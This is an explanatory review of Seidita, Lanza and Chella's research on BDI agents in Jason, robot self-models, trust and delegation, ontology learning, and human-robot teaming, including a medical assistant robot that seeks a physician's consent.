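# Valeria Seidita and Francesco Lanza on BDI agents, robot self-models and human–robot teams

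## What are BDI agents, and what did Seidita and Lanza want to add to them?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it might try to achieve (its desires) and what it has committed to achieving (its intentions). Programmers have built such agents since the 1990s. They write the goals and the plans for reaching them, and the program chooses which plan to use as it runs. Since 2018, Valeria Seidita and Francesco Lanza, working with Antonio Chella at the University of Palermo, have extended BDI agents for robots that work in teams with people. They wanted a robot that could represent what it can do, notice when it cannot do it, and tell its human partner why.

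### The work and its funding

The project began with an architecture, a scheme of the modules a robot teammate would need and the connections between them. The group presented it at a workshop in Palermo in July 2018, and Chella, Lanza and Seidita (2019) published it as *A cognitive architecture for human-robot teaming interaction*. The robot begins each decision by observing the environment, its own "inner world" of capabilities, emotions and attitudes of trust, and the same things in its partner. In a companion paper from 2018, the group reworked the reasoning cycle of Jason, the platform it uses to program its agents.

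In 2019 the group worked with Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council, who had spent two decades on a theory of trust and delegation. In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues gave the humanoid robot NAO a self-model, a stored representation of its own abilities and state and of what each of its actions requires. Lanza, Seidita and Chella (2020), in *Agents and robots for collaborating and supporting physicians in healthcare scenarios*, proposed a system that picks the most useful plan for a situation it has no ready answer to, then asks the physician to approve the choice. Lanza's doctoral thesis, *Human-Robot Teaming Interaction* (2021), which Chella and Seidita co-tutored, covers the architecture, the self-model and the medical design.

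The later papers focus on explanation. In *Can agents talk about what they are doing?* (2022), Seidita, Lanza and colleagues programmed agents to send messages to themselves and display those messages to people, a technical version of inner speech. In *Agents Showing Self-Disclosure* (2023), Seidita, Sabella and Chella sketched a design method for robots that volunteer information about their abilities, intentions and limits. Lanza did not co-write that paper, but he did co-write a journal article that year, *Agent talks about itself*. The most recent paper, Seidita and Chella's *Enhancing Robotic Systems in Healthcare* (2024), maps the concepts of agent programming onto the software that engineers use to simulate robots.

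The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded much of this work. One award, FA9550-17-1-0232, ended with a final report in March 2019 (Chella, *Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships*). The 2022 paper acknowledges a second, FA9550-19-1-7025.

### A teammate that must decide while it works

When a person and a robot share a job, the robot must continually decide which actions to take itself and which to leave to its partner or ask its partner to do. Castelfranchi and colleagues hold that designers cannot fix these decisions in advance, because the surroundings keep changing and are often unknown, and because the right division of labour depends on who the partners are. Chella adds that nobody can pre-program a robot for a task when the robot acquires the relevant knowledge only while doing it.

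How serious this is depends on the job, and Lanza distinguishes three cases. If the team knows its environment in advance and the environment doesn't change, ordinary BDI programming is enough. If the robot has physical limits, or the environment obstructs it, the robot can ask the person to step in, and existing tools can handle that too if the programmer treats the request properly. The hard case is a robot that knows only part of its environment and whose designers did not supply all the plans and knowledge it will need. Lanza also uses Qureshi and colleagues' four levels of adaptivity. At the first level a system reacts as its designers specified, at the second it picks the best of several ready-made strategies, at the third it assembles strategies while running, and at the fourth it can change its own specification. A BDI agent that chooses among stored plans is at the second level,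 but Lanza's hard case needs at least the third.

The group looked to all-human teams for a solution. In *Human-robot teaming*, Chella, Lanza and colleagues (2019) set out to study how such teams work and to reproduce this in a robot. Lanza describes a human team member as someone who knows the common goal and which parts of it he can do. He watches what the others are doing, asks for help with what he cannot do, and can explain why he cannot do it. The whole design depends on the assumption that a robot built on this pattern will make a good partner. But the robot might have failings that no human colleague has, and its partner might need to hear about those first.

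### Beliefs, desires and intentions at work

The BDI model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, the reasoning by which people decide what to do. It consists of deliberation, which is deciding which state of affairs to pursue, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to reach it. In a program, "belief", "desire" and "intention" have narrow technical senses. A belief is a symbolic statement in a database, such as `has(key)`. A desire is a possible state of affairs that can influence the agent's choices without obliging it to act, and an intention is a state of affairs that the agent has decided to bring about.

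Anand Rao turned this model into a programming language, AgentSpeak, and Jason runs an extended version of it. One extension that matters a good deal for robots is belief updating. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) points out that AgentSpeak has no mechanism of its own for this, whereas a Jason agent can revise its beliefs from what it perceives.

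The programmer's main job is to write plans. A plan is a recipe for responding to an event, and it has the form

```
event : context <- actions
```

The context is the set of conditions that must hold before the agent can use the plan. Castelfranchi and colleagues illustrate their thinking with a person who wants to leave a room. Adapted for a robot and written as two Jason plans, the example might look like this:

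```
+!leave_room : door_open <- walk_to(door); go_out.
+!leave_room : has(key)  <- walk_to(door); unlock(door); go_out.
```

The sign `+!` marks a new goal. Both plans respond to the same event. The first applies if the agent believes the door is open, and the second applies if it believes it has the key.

Jason processes such plans in a loop, which Lanza describes in detail. For example, a robot might hold the key and face a closed door.

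1. **Perceive.** The robot's sensor readings become a list of symbolic statements about its surroundings.
2. **Update beliefs.** The agent adds what it newly perceives and deletes what it no longer perceives. Each change counts as an event. The agent also reads its messages at this stage, and a colleague's request to leave the room can arrive as one of them.
3. **Select an event.** The agent handles a single event in each pass. By default it takes the one that has waited longest; here, let it be the new goal `leave_room`.
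4. **Find the relevant plans.** These are the plans whose event part matches, so both plans qualify.
5. **Check the contexts.** The door is closed, so the first plan drops out and only the second is applicable. Had both survived, Jason would by default have taken whichever came first in the programmer's file.
6. **Choose an intention.** The selected plan joins any others already in progress, and the agent picks one of them to advance. The default is to take them in turn.
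7. **Act.** The agent carries out one step, `walk_to(door)`, and the loop starts again.

*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) stresses that an agent handles only one event and one action per pass. As a result, an agent usually has several unfinished plans at once. It also stays responsive, because it perceives its environment again between any two steps. According to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), when no plan applies to an event, the agent goes straight on to choosing which existing intention to advance. A goal with no applicable plan fails unless the programmer has written a recovery plan for that situation. Lanza regards this as Jason's chief weakness for teamwork, since the plan library is static and the agent can neither revise its plans nor compose new ones.

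The code matches the philosophy less closely than their shared vocabulary suggests. Castelfranchi and colleagues treat an agent's desires as the goals listed in its program, while *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* uses "desire set" for the plans that pass the context check. Jason is also designed so that programmers can replace the functions that select events, plans and intentions, and researchers routinely alter the loop to get new behaviour. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), for instance, keeps the three selection functions but copies an incoming event to every intention for which it is relevant. The Palermo group also alters the loop, adding a prediction of an action's result before the robot carries it out.

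The group uses Jason to describe what goes on inside an agent and the CArtAgO framework to represent the agent's environment. CArtAgO treats the environment as a collection of artifacts, each with operations that an agent can call. An artifact can represent a physical object, data or a service. In the example, the door would be an artifact and `unlock` one of its operations. Agents can read and change an artifact's state and use it to share information, so several agents that run the same robot have the same information about the objects around it. On the NAO, Castelfranchi and colleagues filled this virtual environment with beliefs from the robot's perception module and programmed the robot's physical actions as CArtAgO operations.

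### Trust, delegation and literal help

None of this machinery deals with the person on the other side of the team, who has to decide whether to hand the robot a task at all. For that the group turned to Castelfranchi and Falcone. A well-known definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta makes trust a subjective probability: how likely one individual thinks it that another will perform an action on which his or her welfare depends. Castelfranchi and Falcone's concept is wider. It takes in the attitude with which someone predicts and evaluates another's behaviour, the decision to rely on that other, and the act of entrusting. They write trust as a relation between five things:

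TRUST(X Y C τ g<sub>X</sub>)

- X is the trustor, the one who relies on another to reach a goal.
- Y is the trustee, the one relied on.
- C is the context in which the trustee acts. The word here means the surrounding situation and has nothing to do with the context of a Jason plan.
- τ is the causal process that the trustee sets going. It is a pair (α, p), in which α is an act and p its result.
- g<sub>X</sub> is the trustor's goal.

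The result p must include the goal and is sometimes identical to it. Suppose a person at a desk (X) asks a robot (Y) to fetch a key from across the office (C). The act α is the fetching. The result p is that the key is on the desk, the robot is beside it and the robot's battery has run down a little. Only the first of these is the person's goal, g<sub>X</sub>. On this account, trust always concerns a particular task in a particular place, so a person can sensibly trust the robot with the key but not with a cup of coffee.

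Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, which ranges from the trustor directly assigning a task to the trustee acting on the trustor's behalf on its own initiative. The Palermo group considered only a form called literal help, in which the trustor gives the trustee a sub-goal, the actions for reaching it and the expected result. The trustee adopts every sub-goal it receives and no others.

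This arrangement is much simpler than the one the group started from. A robot that gives literal help does not choose at run time between doing a job itself (adopting) and passing it on (delegating), the choice that Castelfranchi and colleagues put at the centre of their problem. Because the robot will attempt whatever it is told to do, the person mainly needs to know whether it can do the job and, if it could not, what went wrong.

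Chella lists direct experience, recommendation, reputation and inference as the origins of trust, and observes that experience and reputation may not help in a fast-changing situation. The person then has to reason about the robot from whatever information is available. In earlier computational models of trust, as Castelfranchi and colleagues describe them, the trustor judges the trustee from past interactions or the reports of third parties. They propose that the trustee should instead supply the means of judging it. The robot should offer a justification, a statement of why an action succeeded, failed or could not be done.

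A standard BDI agent is poorly equipped to give such an explanation. If the robot with the key drops it on the way to the door, the next round of perception removes `has(key)` from the robot's beliefs. But Jason checks a plan's context only when the agent adopts the plan, so the agent continues through the actions in order until `unlock(door)` fails. By then it has every fact it needs for an explanation, but nothing in the program links the missing key to unlocking rather than to walking. The context applies to the whole plan, and the individual actions have no record of the facts they depend on or the abilities they use. The trust relation has the same gap, because it has no variable for the trustee's beliefs.

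A programmer can fill the gap by hand, adding a plan that makes the robot announce that it has lost the key. But such a robot can explain only the failures that somebody foresaw, and in Lanza's hard case nobody foresaw them all. Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore wanted to link every action to everything the robot must know and be able to do to complete it, and they rewrote τ to include this link. They observe that a person leaving a room keeps checking such conditions before and during each movement: that he can stand, that the door needs a key, and that he has the key.

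## How does the robot represent its own abilities and limits?

In the trust relation, a delegated task τ is a pair (α, p), where α is an action and p is its result. The pair doesn't include the robot's beliefs. Castelfranchi and colleagues added them by dividing the task into actions and linking each action to the beliefs it depends on. These links between actions and beliefs are the core of the robot's self-model.

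### From one task to many small ones

They first replace the single act with a set of plans, and the single result with a set of partial results:

α = π<sub>1</sub> ∪ π<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ π<sub>n</sub>

p = p<sub>1</sub> ∪ p<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ p<sub>n</sub>

Each plan then consists of an action γ<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub>, the portion of the agent's beliefs that the action needs:

π<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub> ∘ B<sub>i</sub>

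Substituting this into the first line gives the whole act in terms of actions and beliefs:

α = (γ<sub>1</sub> ∘ B<sub>1</sub>) ∪ (γ<sub>2</sub> ∘ B<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ (γ<sub>n</sub> ∘ B<sub>n</sub>)

The sign ∘ stands for composition, but in practice it just pairs an action with its beliefs. A plan π<sub>i</sub> is therefore smaller than a Jason plan, which can list many actions under one context. For the robot that has to unlock a door and leave the room, the pairs might be:

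| Action γ<sub>i</sub> | Beliefs B<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|
| `walk_to(door)` | where the door is; that the robot can walk |
| `unlock(door)` | that the robot has the key; that its hand can turn it |
| `go_out` | that the door is open |

If the robot drops the key, the belief that becomes false belongs to the second row, so the robot can now connect the lost key with unlocking and not with walking. The `leave_room` plan, by contrast, had one context for all three actions. Ordinary Jason also allows the finer division if the programmer makes each action a sub-goal with its own context, as the group's example program does.

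The notation doesn't specify the order of actions, because a union has no order, so the sequence has to come from the Jason program. Castelfranchi and colleagues also set the result equal to the trustor's goal (g<sub>X</sub> ≡ p), although the original theory only required the result to include the goal. The new definition drops side effects, such as a partly drained battery, from the task description, and the robot can take account of them only if a designer lists them among the beliefs for some action.

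### What the designers supply and what the robot does

Chella divides the work into two layers, one for design and one for running the robot. The designers take four steps:

1. They split the overall goal into smaller goals.
2. They describe the environment with concepts (things one can say something about), predicates (their properties, states and constraints) and actions that can change them.
3. They work out plans for each goal and assign a goal to the robot if it has the necessary capabilities.
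4. They draw an assignment tree, a diagram that links every action to the capabilities and knowledge it requires.

In this scheme, the robot is part of the environment. The designers describe its battery the same way they describe a box on the floor, and the agent uses the same mechanisms to reason about both. The raw readings are easy to get because the NAO's software library provides battery level, temperature and joint positions (Lanza, Seidita and colleagues, 2019, *Inside the Robot's Mind During Human-Robot Interaction*).

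While the robot runs, two added functions use the tree. The group inserts them into a general loop of practical reasoning, which it takes from the Jason textbook and cites by line number. In lines 1 to 4 the agent gathers beliefs and initial goals, in lines 5 to 7 it decides what to pursue and how, and from line 8 it acts and monitors the outcome. The first function is

Ac ← action(B<sub>αi</sub>, Cap)

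Its inputs are the beliefs linked to an action α<sub>i</sub> and the agent's capabilities for that action. Chella places it at "7.bis", so the robot consults its abilities after deliberating and before acting.

The second function belongs to the monitoring stage. Line 9 tests whether the intention has succeeded or become impossible. There the group adds a short routine that goes through the actions, evaluates each one and computes

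J ← justify(α<sub>i</sub>, B<sub>αi</sub>)

where J is the justification. The routine runs for every action, so in principle it yields reasons for successes as well as failures. Chella and Castelfranchi and colleagues mention two other things the robot could do at this point, re-planning and asking the person for information, but the 2019 workshop paper leaves both to future work. The group specifies what goes into `action` and `justify` but gives no rule for computing what comes out. The only place to see how the robot arrives at a reason is therefore the example program.

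### The NAO carries a box

Castelfranchi and colleagues gave a NAO the job of moving a box across a room. They had marked the objects with landmarks that the robot could recognise, and its recorded capabilities included grasping a small box and telling boxes apart by size. The relevant part of the assignment tree, with the beliefs as the program uses them, is:

```
BoxInTheRightPosition            (goal)
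    FoundBox                     (sub-goal)
    BoxGrasped                   (sub-goal)
    ReachedPosition              (sub-goal)
        goAhead                  (action)
            batteryLimit, batteryLevel      (beliefs)
        holdBox                  (action)
            dropped, visionParameters       (beliefs)
```

The published program for the last sub-goal is schematic. It calls `goAhead` as if it were a basic action but then defines it as a goal with plans of its own, and the name `execActions` stands in for the actual movements. Tidied into Jason's syntax, it comes to roughly this:

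```
+!reached_position <- !go_ahead; !hold_box.

+!go_ahead : limit(X) & level(Y) & Y < X  <- say("Please charge me.").
+!go_ahead : limit(X) & level(Y) & Y >= X <- walk.

+!hold_box : dropped(false) & vision(V) <- hold(V).
+!hold_box : dropped(true)              <- say("I dropped the box.").
```

The plans' contexts serve as the two functions. Castelfranchi and colleagues note that their model only adds a way to match knowledge to actions and does not change how a programmer writes an agent.

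Suppose the battery limit is 20% (all battery figures here are invented). At 60%, the second `go_ahead` plan applies and the robot walks. At 12%, the first applies and the robot asks to be charged. At exactly 20%, it still walks because the level is not below the limit. Similarly, the robot keeps holding the box if it believes it still has it, and says so if it believes it has dropped it.

The program checks less than the theory describes, because Jason checks a plan's context only when the agent adopts the plan. If the robot sets off at 21% and falls to 17% on the way, nothing in these lines makes it stop or speak. Castelfranchi and colleagues describe the NAO as walking and holding the box at the same time, but the semicolon in the first plan makes it do one after the other. A robot that followed the code literally could drop the box at its first step, walk to the destination and only then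 report the loss. Jason would still count the sub-goal as achieved, because the plan ends normally once the robot has apologized aloud. The program that ran on the robot may have handled these cases better than the excerpt does.

No human teammate took part in the demonstration. In the full design, a person would point out the object and its destination, but the researchers simulated this command by assigning the goal in code. They published photographs of the NAO working and giving its justification, but did not report the number of trials or failures. The demonstration shows that a NAO can run this kind of program, but not how often the reasons it gives are right.

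### Does the robot work out its own reasons?

Castelfranchi and colleagues want robots to reason about themselves and infer why an action has failed. In the NAO program, this inference is a single step. The agent compares two numbers or checks whether one statement is true, and the result selects a plan containing a sentence that someone wrote in advance for that failure, such as a flat battery or a dropped box. The group set out to improve on hand-written solutions but produced another one, although by a more systematic method.

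An assignment tree makes designers work out what the robot must know and be able to do for each action, so they are likely to overlook less. Lanza adds that the decomposition makes it possible to identify the action that caused a failure. It also makes a more general `justify` function feasible, though the NAO program does not contain one. Because each action has its own list of beliefs, one routine could find the belief with the wrong value and insert it into a template such as "I cannot do this action because this condition does not hold." Chella describes a similar approach, in which a robot finds the unmet precondition, infers from it why the plan failed and sends the reason to its teammates. Programmers would still have to foresee what each action needs, but they would no longer have to write a sentence for every way it can go wrong.

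Even a general routine could report only the conditions on its list. The group's description of a box includes its weight, but the beliefs printed for `holdBox` do not. If the box were too heavy, the robot would drop it and announce that it had dropped it, which its partner could already see. If the battery sensor stopped reporting, the belief about the battery level would disappear, neither `go_ahead` plan would apply, and the goal would fail without the robot saying anything, even though its partner would need to know about the limit.

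Capabilities raise a harder problem. The NAO's model includes the ability to grasp a small box because its designers put it there. People usually learn their limits by failing, but if the robot's grip weakened with wear, nothing in the published mechanism would revise that entry, even after repeated failures. The NAO can check whether the known conditions for an action currently hold, which is a useful part of knowing its limits, but it cannot discover a condition that its designers missed.

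### Adding an unknown part to the self-model

A robot may learn that one of its components is faulty without having any concept of that component, in which case it has only a name for it. In *Knowledge acquisition through introspection in Human-Robot Cooperation*, Chella, Lanza and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for adding the missing knowledge at run time, which was one step towards a self-model that grows. Lanza calls the method Kewap in his thesis.

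The method works on an ontology, a structured store of concepts, their instances and the relations between them. In the robot's ontology, for example, Processor is a kind of Device, Device is a kind of Object, and a particular camera is an instance of Camera. Pilato, Rizzo and colleagues had already built a humanoid that kept an ontology of its physical structure and functions and used it to describe its state in words (*Human-robot interaction based on introspective capability*, 2012). The Palermo method deals with a part that is missing from the ontology.

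Chella's example is a Pepper robot with a faulty CPU. The fault was not real: the researchers forced the diagnosis and set the name of the damaged part to "cpu" by hand. The robot first has to decide whether it already has this concept. It compares the new word with every label in its ontology, using a weighted sum:

similarity = 0.7 × Jaro-Winkler + 0.3 × Wu-Palmer

The Jaro-Winkler score compares two words' spelling, and the Wu-Palmer score compares their meaning. The Wu-Palmer score is based on WordNet, a large database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and measures how far down the words' nearest common ancestor lies. If the best match scores above 0.9, the robot treats the part as an instance of the matching concept. Otherwise it creates a new concept.

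With these weights, the test mostly measures spelling. By the standard Jaro formula, "cpu" and "processor" score about 0.46, so even with the maximum score for meaning, the total would be only 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.62. A robot that already had a concept for the part under another name would therefore usually fail to recognise it and would add a duplicate. Chella reports that a heavier weight on spelling identified concepts better in the group's experiments, but gives no figures for the alternatives.

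No label passed the threshold for "cpu", so the robot had to find a place for a new concept. The candidates are fragments of the ontology, which may be single concepts or short chains such as Device–Processor. Chella scores them as follows:

1. For each concept c, the Wu-Palmer similarity between c and the new word w serves as P(c|w).
2. The number of senses that WordNet lists for c, divided by 117,000 (the number of sets of synonyms in WordNet), serves as P(c), a measure of how widespread the concept is.
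3. The concept's score is P(c|w) × log(P(c|w) / P(c)), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all concepts. Concepts score well if they are close in meaning to the new word and not merely common.
4. A fragment's score is the average for the concepts in it, which favours single concepts over long chains.

These scores feed into a Pitman-Yor process, a probability distribution that other researchers had used to learn grammars. It draws fragments one after another, and those it has drawn often become more likely to come up again. Suppose the process has made i − 1 draws and fragment k has come up n<sub>k</sub> times. The next draw repeats fragment k with probability

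(n<sub>k</sub> − α) / (i − 1 + β)

and otherwise takes a new fragment according to the scores above. Here α and β are settings of the process, and α has nothing to do with the act in the trust relation. Lanza gives their values as α = 2 and β = 0.3. In Chella's formula those values would make the chance of repeating the first fragment negative, (1 − 2) / (1 + 0.3), so the two documents have probably swapped the letters.

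For "cpu" the results were:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Processor | 0.04662 |
| Camera | 0.03195 |
| Memory | 0.01704 |
| Device–Processor | 0.01251 |

The robot chose the option with the highest score and added CPU as a kind of Processor, with the chip, an Atom E3845, as an instance. The choice is sensible, but Processor scored only about 1.5 times as high as Camera, and the method sets no minimum score or margin below which the robot should ask a person. The robot did not repair anything, but Chella presents the example as the first step towards self-repair, since a robot that knows the part is a processor could look for a replacement among its spares.

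Chella lists only eight other test words. The method put kiwi and watermelon under Fruit, frog under Animal, Linux under Software, sonar under Sensor and voltage under Energy, and it recognised that the ontology already contained cat and pencil. Domain experts validated the results, but these eight are only some of those the group obtained, and Chella gives no error rate. The voltage result also shows that the concept nearest in meaning isn't always the right parent, because links in the ontology mean "is a kind of" and voltage is not a kind of energy.

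A later chapter of Chella's report claims that the method outperforms a set of classifiers at deciding where a robot should put an unfamiliar object. The data came from twelve kitchens, ten simulated and two real. The claim may be true, but the chapter offers no evidence for it. The experiments section describes the task and the data but gives no scores for any method, and a worked example has a dash where a probability should be.

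### "Self-modeling" and "self-consciousness"

Castelfranchi and colleagues call the NAO's mechanism "self-modeling". Chella's report to the Air Force describes much the same mechanism, with the same equations and box, but calls it "self-consciousness", a change of name that adds nothing to what the robot can do. In the algorithm, `justify` also becomes `explain`.

Chella defines the stronger term, self-consciousness, in connection with the ontology. In this account, the facts that a robot stores and can reason about make up its awareness of the world. The robot is self-conscious when it introspects, which means that it examines those facts through specific "mental actions" and produces new facts about its own knowledge. The two mental actions are searching for a matching concept and placing a new one. The robot uses them to answer questions that Chella phrases as "Do I know such entity?"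 and "What is this entity?"

This definition concerns information, not experience or feeling. It is also easy to meet. A library catalogue that reported having no book on a subject and then suggested a shelf for one would nearly meet it. "Self-modeling" is the better name because it describes what the group built without suggesting an inner life, which neither demonstration was designed to detect.

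Chella's account is also easier to inspect than a trained neural network, since anyone can trace the scores and see why Processor scored higher than Camera. But the ontology and the NAO's justifications are not yet connected. They could be, because Chella's design lets the robot generate beliefs from the ontology when it receives a goal. In the published examples, however, no action lists the CPU as a requirement, so the Pepper could tell its partner that its processor is faulty but not which jobs it can no longer do.

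## How does the architecture take account of the human partner?

The self-model covers only the robot. To divide a job sensibly, a robot also needs to know what its partner can do, what they are doing now and how far to rely on them. The group's teaming architecture has a place for this information. Chella treats a person as an "intentional agent" in the robot's environment, with objectives, capabilities and the power to change things, and a box as an "unintentional agent", which has a state but no objectives.

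### The modules

The architecture adds memory, motivation and prediction to an ordinary loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. Lanza based its general structure on the "standard model of the mind", in which John Laird and colleagues had combined the common features of several earlier cognitive architectures.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observation | Converts what the robot senses, including other agents' actions, into beliefs |
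| Memory | Stores facts, know-how, goals and motivations |
| Motivation | Part of memory; holds inner states, such as emotion and trust in oneself and others, that influence decisions |
| Anticipation | Predicts the result of a candidate action before the robot carries it out |
| Current situation | The state of the world that the robot expects from the action it has selected |
| Situation queue | Alternatives to fall back on, each with preconditions, objectives and expected results |
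| Action selection | Chooses an action in the light of memory and the prediction |
| Execution | Moves the robot or sends a message |

Chella explains the need for these modules with an example of two people looking after a disabled patient. During a meal the patient spills a glass of water, and nobody has assigned the cleaning to either carer. One of them starts to clean the patient, so the other picks up the glass. If a robot replaced the second carer, the same meal could produce each of the three cases the group distinguishes.

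Suppose nothing unexpected happens and the robot only has to bring the glass from a side table. It gets the glass's position from observation, and the goal and a plan from memory. It anticipates that the glass will end up beside the plate, and goes ahead. The prediction adds little, because the programmer has already worked out what each action does. Chella calls this collaboration "only apparent", since neither partner needs the other's help.

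The robot knows how to fetch a glass, but if the glass is on a shelf too high for its arms, it finds that it cannot reach it. It asks the carer to take the glass down and then carries on. Chella thinks a programmer can handle this by customizing existing Jason classes. The robot has to know its own reach and assume that a person can reach higher, but it doesn't have to know what the carer is thinking.

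The spilled glass is the hard case because the robot has to notice that the carer has turned to the patient, predict that she will clean him, and conclude that the glass is its own job. In the architecture, it would abandon its current situation, take an alternative from the queue and check the predicted result before acting. Its trust in the carer would also affect the choice, since a robot that doubted her might go to the patient itself. The architecture has a place for each of these pieces of information, but no method for predicting from the carer's movement what she will do next.

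### Changes to the Jason cycle

The group built the modules into Jason by extending its reasoning cycle. In Lanza's version, each pass runs as follows:

1. **Perceive.** The agent reads its inner state as well as its surroundings. Examples of inner readings are execution time, stress level and emotional state.
2. **Update motivations.** Each inner reading starts as a belief, and the agent converts it into a motivation. A *motivation base*, which extends Jason's belief base, stores the results. The *motivation update function* brings in new readings, and the *motivation revision function* adds or deletes single entries.
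3. **Select an event.** Before taking the next event, the agent rebuilds the queue of events to take account of the situations it predicted on the previous pass.
4. **Choose a plan.** This step is the same as in ordinary Jason.
5. **Select an intention.** A function called `simulate` takes the agent's intentions and motivations and produces a queue of situations. Another, `verify`, checks them.
6. **Act.** The situation at the head of the queue becomes the current situation, and the agent executes it. The rest of the queue goes back to step 3 on the next pass.

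The new functions belong to a class called `AgentMotivated`, which extends Jason's `Agent` class, so extended and ordinary agents can run side by side. In the code, a situation is a kind of intention, so the word covers both a predicted state of the world and the action that leads to it.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how `simulate` and `verify` work. Lanza gives no rule for how stress, for example, changes the queue, so two programmers could follow the design and build robots that react to stress in opposite ways. The inputs also differ between documents. In Chella's class diagram, event selection uses motivations and intention selection uses situations, while Lanza's pseudo-code reverses them. The pseudo-code makes more sense, because situations do not exist until the agent has selected among its intentions.

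A bigger problem is that step 4 has not changed, so by default the agent still picks a plan by its place in the file, before it has predicted anything. Anticipation can therefore help the robot choose among the things it has already committed to, but not between two ways of doing the same thing. Suppose the robot could reach the glass by a short route past the carer or a longer one behind her. If the plan for the short route came first in the file, the robot would commit to it and only then simulate it. Lanza intends the agent to look for alternative plans if the prediction is bad, but the pseudo-code contains no step that would switch it to the longer route.

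### How much of the partner's mind is modelled?

Chella describes the anticipation module as a simplified theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone else. The design has room for one, since the motivation base can hold entries about trust in other people and anticipation is supposed to cover other agents' actions as well as the robot's own. But the inner readings that fill the motivation base are the robot's. No function in the extended cycle infers what the carer believes or wants from observing her, and `simulate` has no separate input for her next action.

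Suppose the carer leaves a glass on the table and goes out, and the robot then moves it to the shelf. To predict where she will look when she returns, the robot needs two statements:

```
at(glass, shelf)
believes(carer, at(glass, table))
```

A Jason programmer could write the second by hand, but the architecture has no rule for creating such a statement or for keeping it unchanged when the robot's own belief changes.

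The group's work on memory, by contrast, tries to keep every agent's beliefs the same. In an early design, each software agent consulted the robot's ontology directly, which was slow and left some agents with outdated beliefs. Lanza solved this with an agent called Jino, which keeps one current version of every belief and broadcasts changes to the other agents. This works well for the software inside a robot, where an outdated belief is an error. But a carer who has been out of the room does not receive the broadcast, and the robot needs to remember her outdated belief.

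The group recognized that this part was unfinished. In 2019, Lanza and colleagues listed a theory of mind for both human and robot among their future directions, and Castelfranchi and colleagues also left the robot's theory of the other's mind to later work. Lanza's thesis goes somewhat further with a model for estimating trust, developed with Samuele Vinanzi, Angelo Cangelosi and the Palermo group. It includes a Bayesian model of belief and an "engagement expert system". The researchers built one of its modules in ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, but Lanza presents the model as theoretical. Trust is also only one part of what a robot might need to know about its partner. A robot could be sure that the carer is reliable and still not know where she thinks the glass is.

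The 2024 paper by Seidita and Chella does not add a partner model either, because none of the agent concepts it maps onto ROS and robot simulators represents what a human partner believes.

### Showing the partner what the robot predicts

Lanza and colleagues implemented anticipation in one form, a simulator that a person could watch. They connected a NAO robot to Unreal Engine 4, software for making video games, and displayed a virtual version of the room as the robot represented it.

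In one demonstration, the NAO had to reach a position in a room that contained a person and an obstacle. Before it moved, an avatar of the robot walked the planned path on the screen. After the NAO set off, the researchers confronted it with a second obstacle that was not in its ontology. The robot stopped, the new obstacle appeared on the screen, and the robot computed another path, which the avatar again walked first.

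The simulator was most useful when the robot failed. The NAO sometimes gave up even though a path was free. The simulator showed the first obstacle in the right place, but it also showed a second one in front of the robot, where the room had none. The NAO had turned slightly inaccurately while going round the first obstacle, misread its sensors and registered the same object as a new one. This would have been hard to work out by watching only the robot.

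In the other demonstration, a person could explore what the robot knew. The robot's task was to carry objects for the person, and its ontology began with the concept Object and two kinds of object, Furniture and Cutlery. Furniture was marked as heavy, so the robot would not carry it. The person saw each concept as a "mind corridor", with showcases leading to narrower concepts. When the robot saw a fork, it asked the person what it was, and a Fork corridor opened off Cutlery. In another case, the robot had filed the fork under Furniture and refused to carry it, and the person could find the reason in the corridors.

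These cases are good evidence that the display can help a person find a fault. They also show a weakness in anticipation, because the simulator uses the robot's own beliefs. The avatar would find the path blocked by the same phantom obstacle, so the robot could not have discovered its mistake by simulating the walk again, and a person had to find it by comparing the screen with the room.

In the 2019 version, data travelled only from the robot to the simulator, so the simulation could not influence the robot's decisions. Lanza's thesis describes a return path, in which the agents receive the result of the simulation and make another plan if it failed, but illustrates this with the same walk across the room. Lanza and colleagues left the situation queue out of the demonstration, and the avatar represented only the robot, with no prediction of the person's movements. They conclude that the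 simulator improves the quality of interaction, but they base this on their own impression of two simple scenarios, and they recruited no participants and reported no measurements.

### A doctor as the partner

The medical design gives the human a more definite role, because the robot has to ask for permission. Lanza, Seidita and Chella imagine a patient, Alice, who has chronic bronchitis and lives at home with a robot called MyRob. Her physician, Dr Haus, supervises from his office. Six types of agent divide the work:

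- The Vision agent recognizes objects and detects whether Alice is sitting, standing or lying down.
- The Sensor agent collects other readings.
- The Motion agent moves the robot.
- The Knowledge Manager stores the data and keeps it up to date.
- The Planner selects plans.
- The Virtual Assistant runs on the doctor's computer, where it displays data and alerts and sends his instructions to the Planner.

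Suppose Dr Haus has told MyRob to open the window whenever the air quality falls below a threshold. The air gets worse, but Alice now has a fever. MyRob recognizes that the conditions for opening the window no longer hold. It reports the fever and asks whether it may leave the window shut and give her paracetamol. It waits for consent even if it already has a suitable plan. If it has no suitable plan, it asks the doctor what to do.

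Dr Haus can also prescribe a new therapy while the robot is running. He enters a triggering event, the conditions for the treatment and a list of procedures, and the Virtual Assistant translates them into a Jason plan. With the group's action names and an invented threshold and dose, a simplified plan might be:

```
+fever(alice) : temperature(alice, T) & T > 38
    <- search_medicine(paracetamol);
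       prepare_medicine(paracetamol, 500);
       take_drug_to(alice);
       check_therapy_taken_by(alice);
       signal_to_physician(haus).
```

The group's most practical answer to the problem of missing plans is to have someone who knows what to do supply a plan when the robot needs one. This person does not have to be a programmer, but can combine only actions that programmers have already given the robot.

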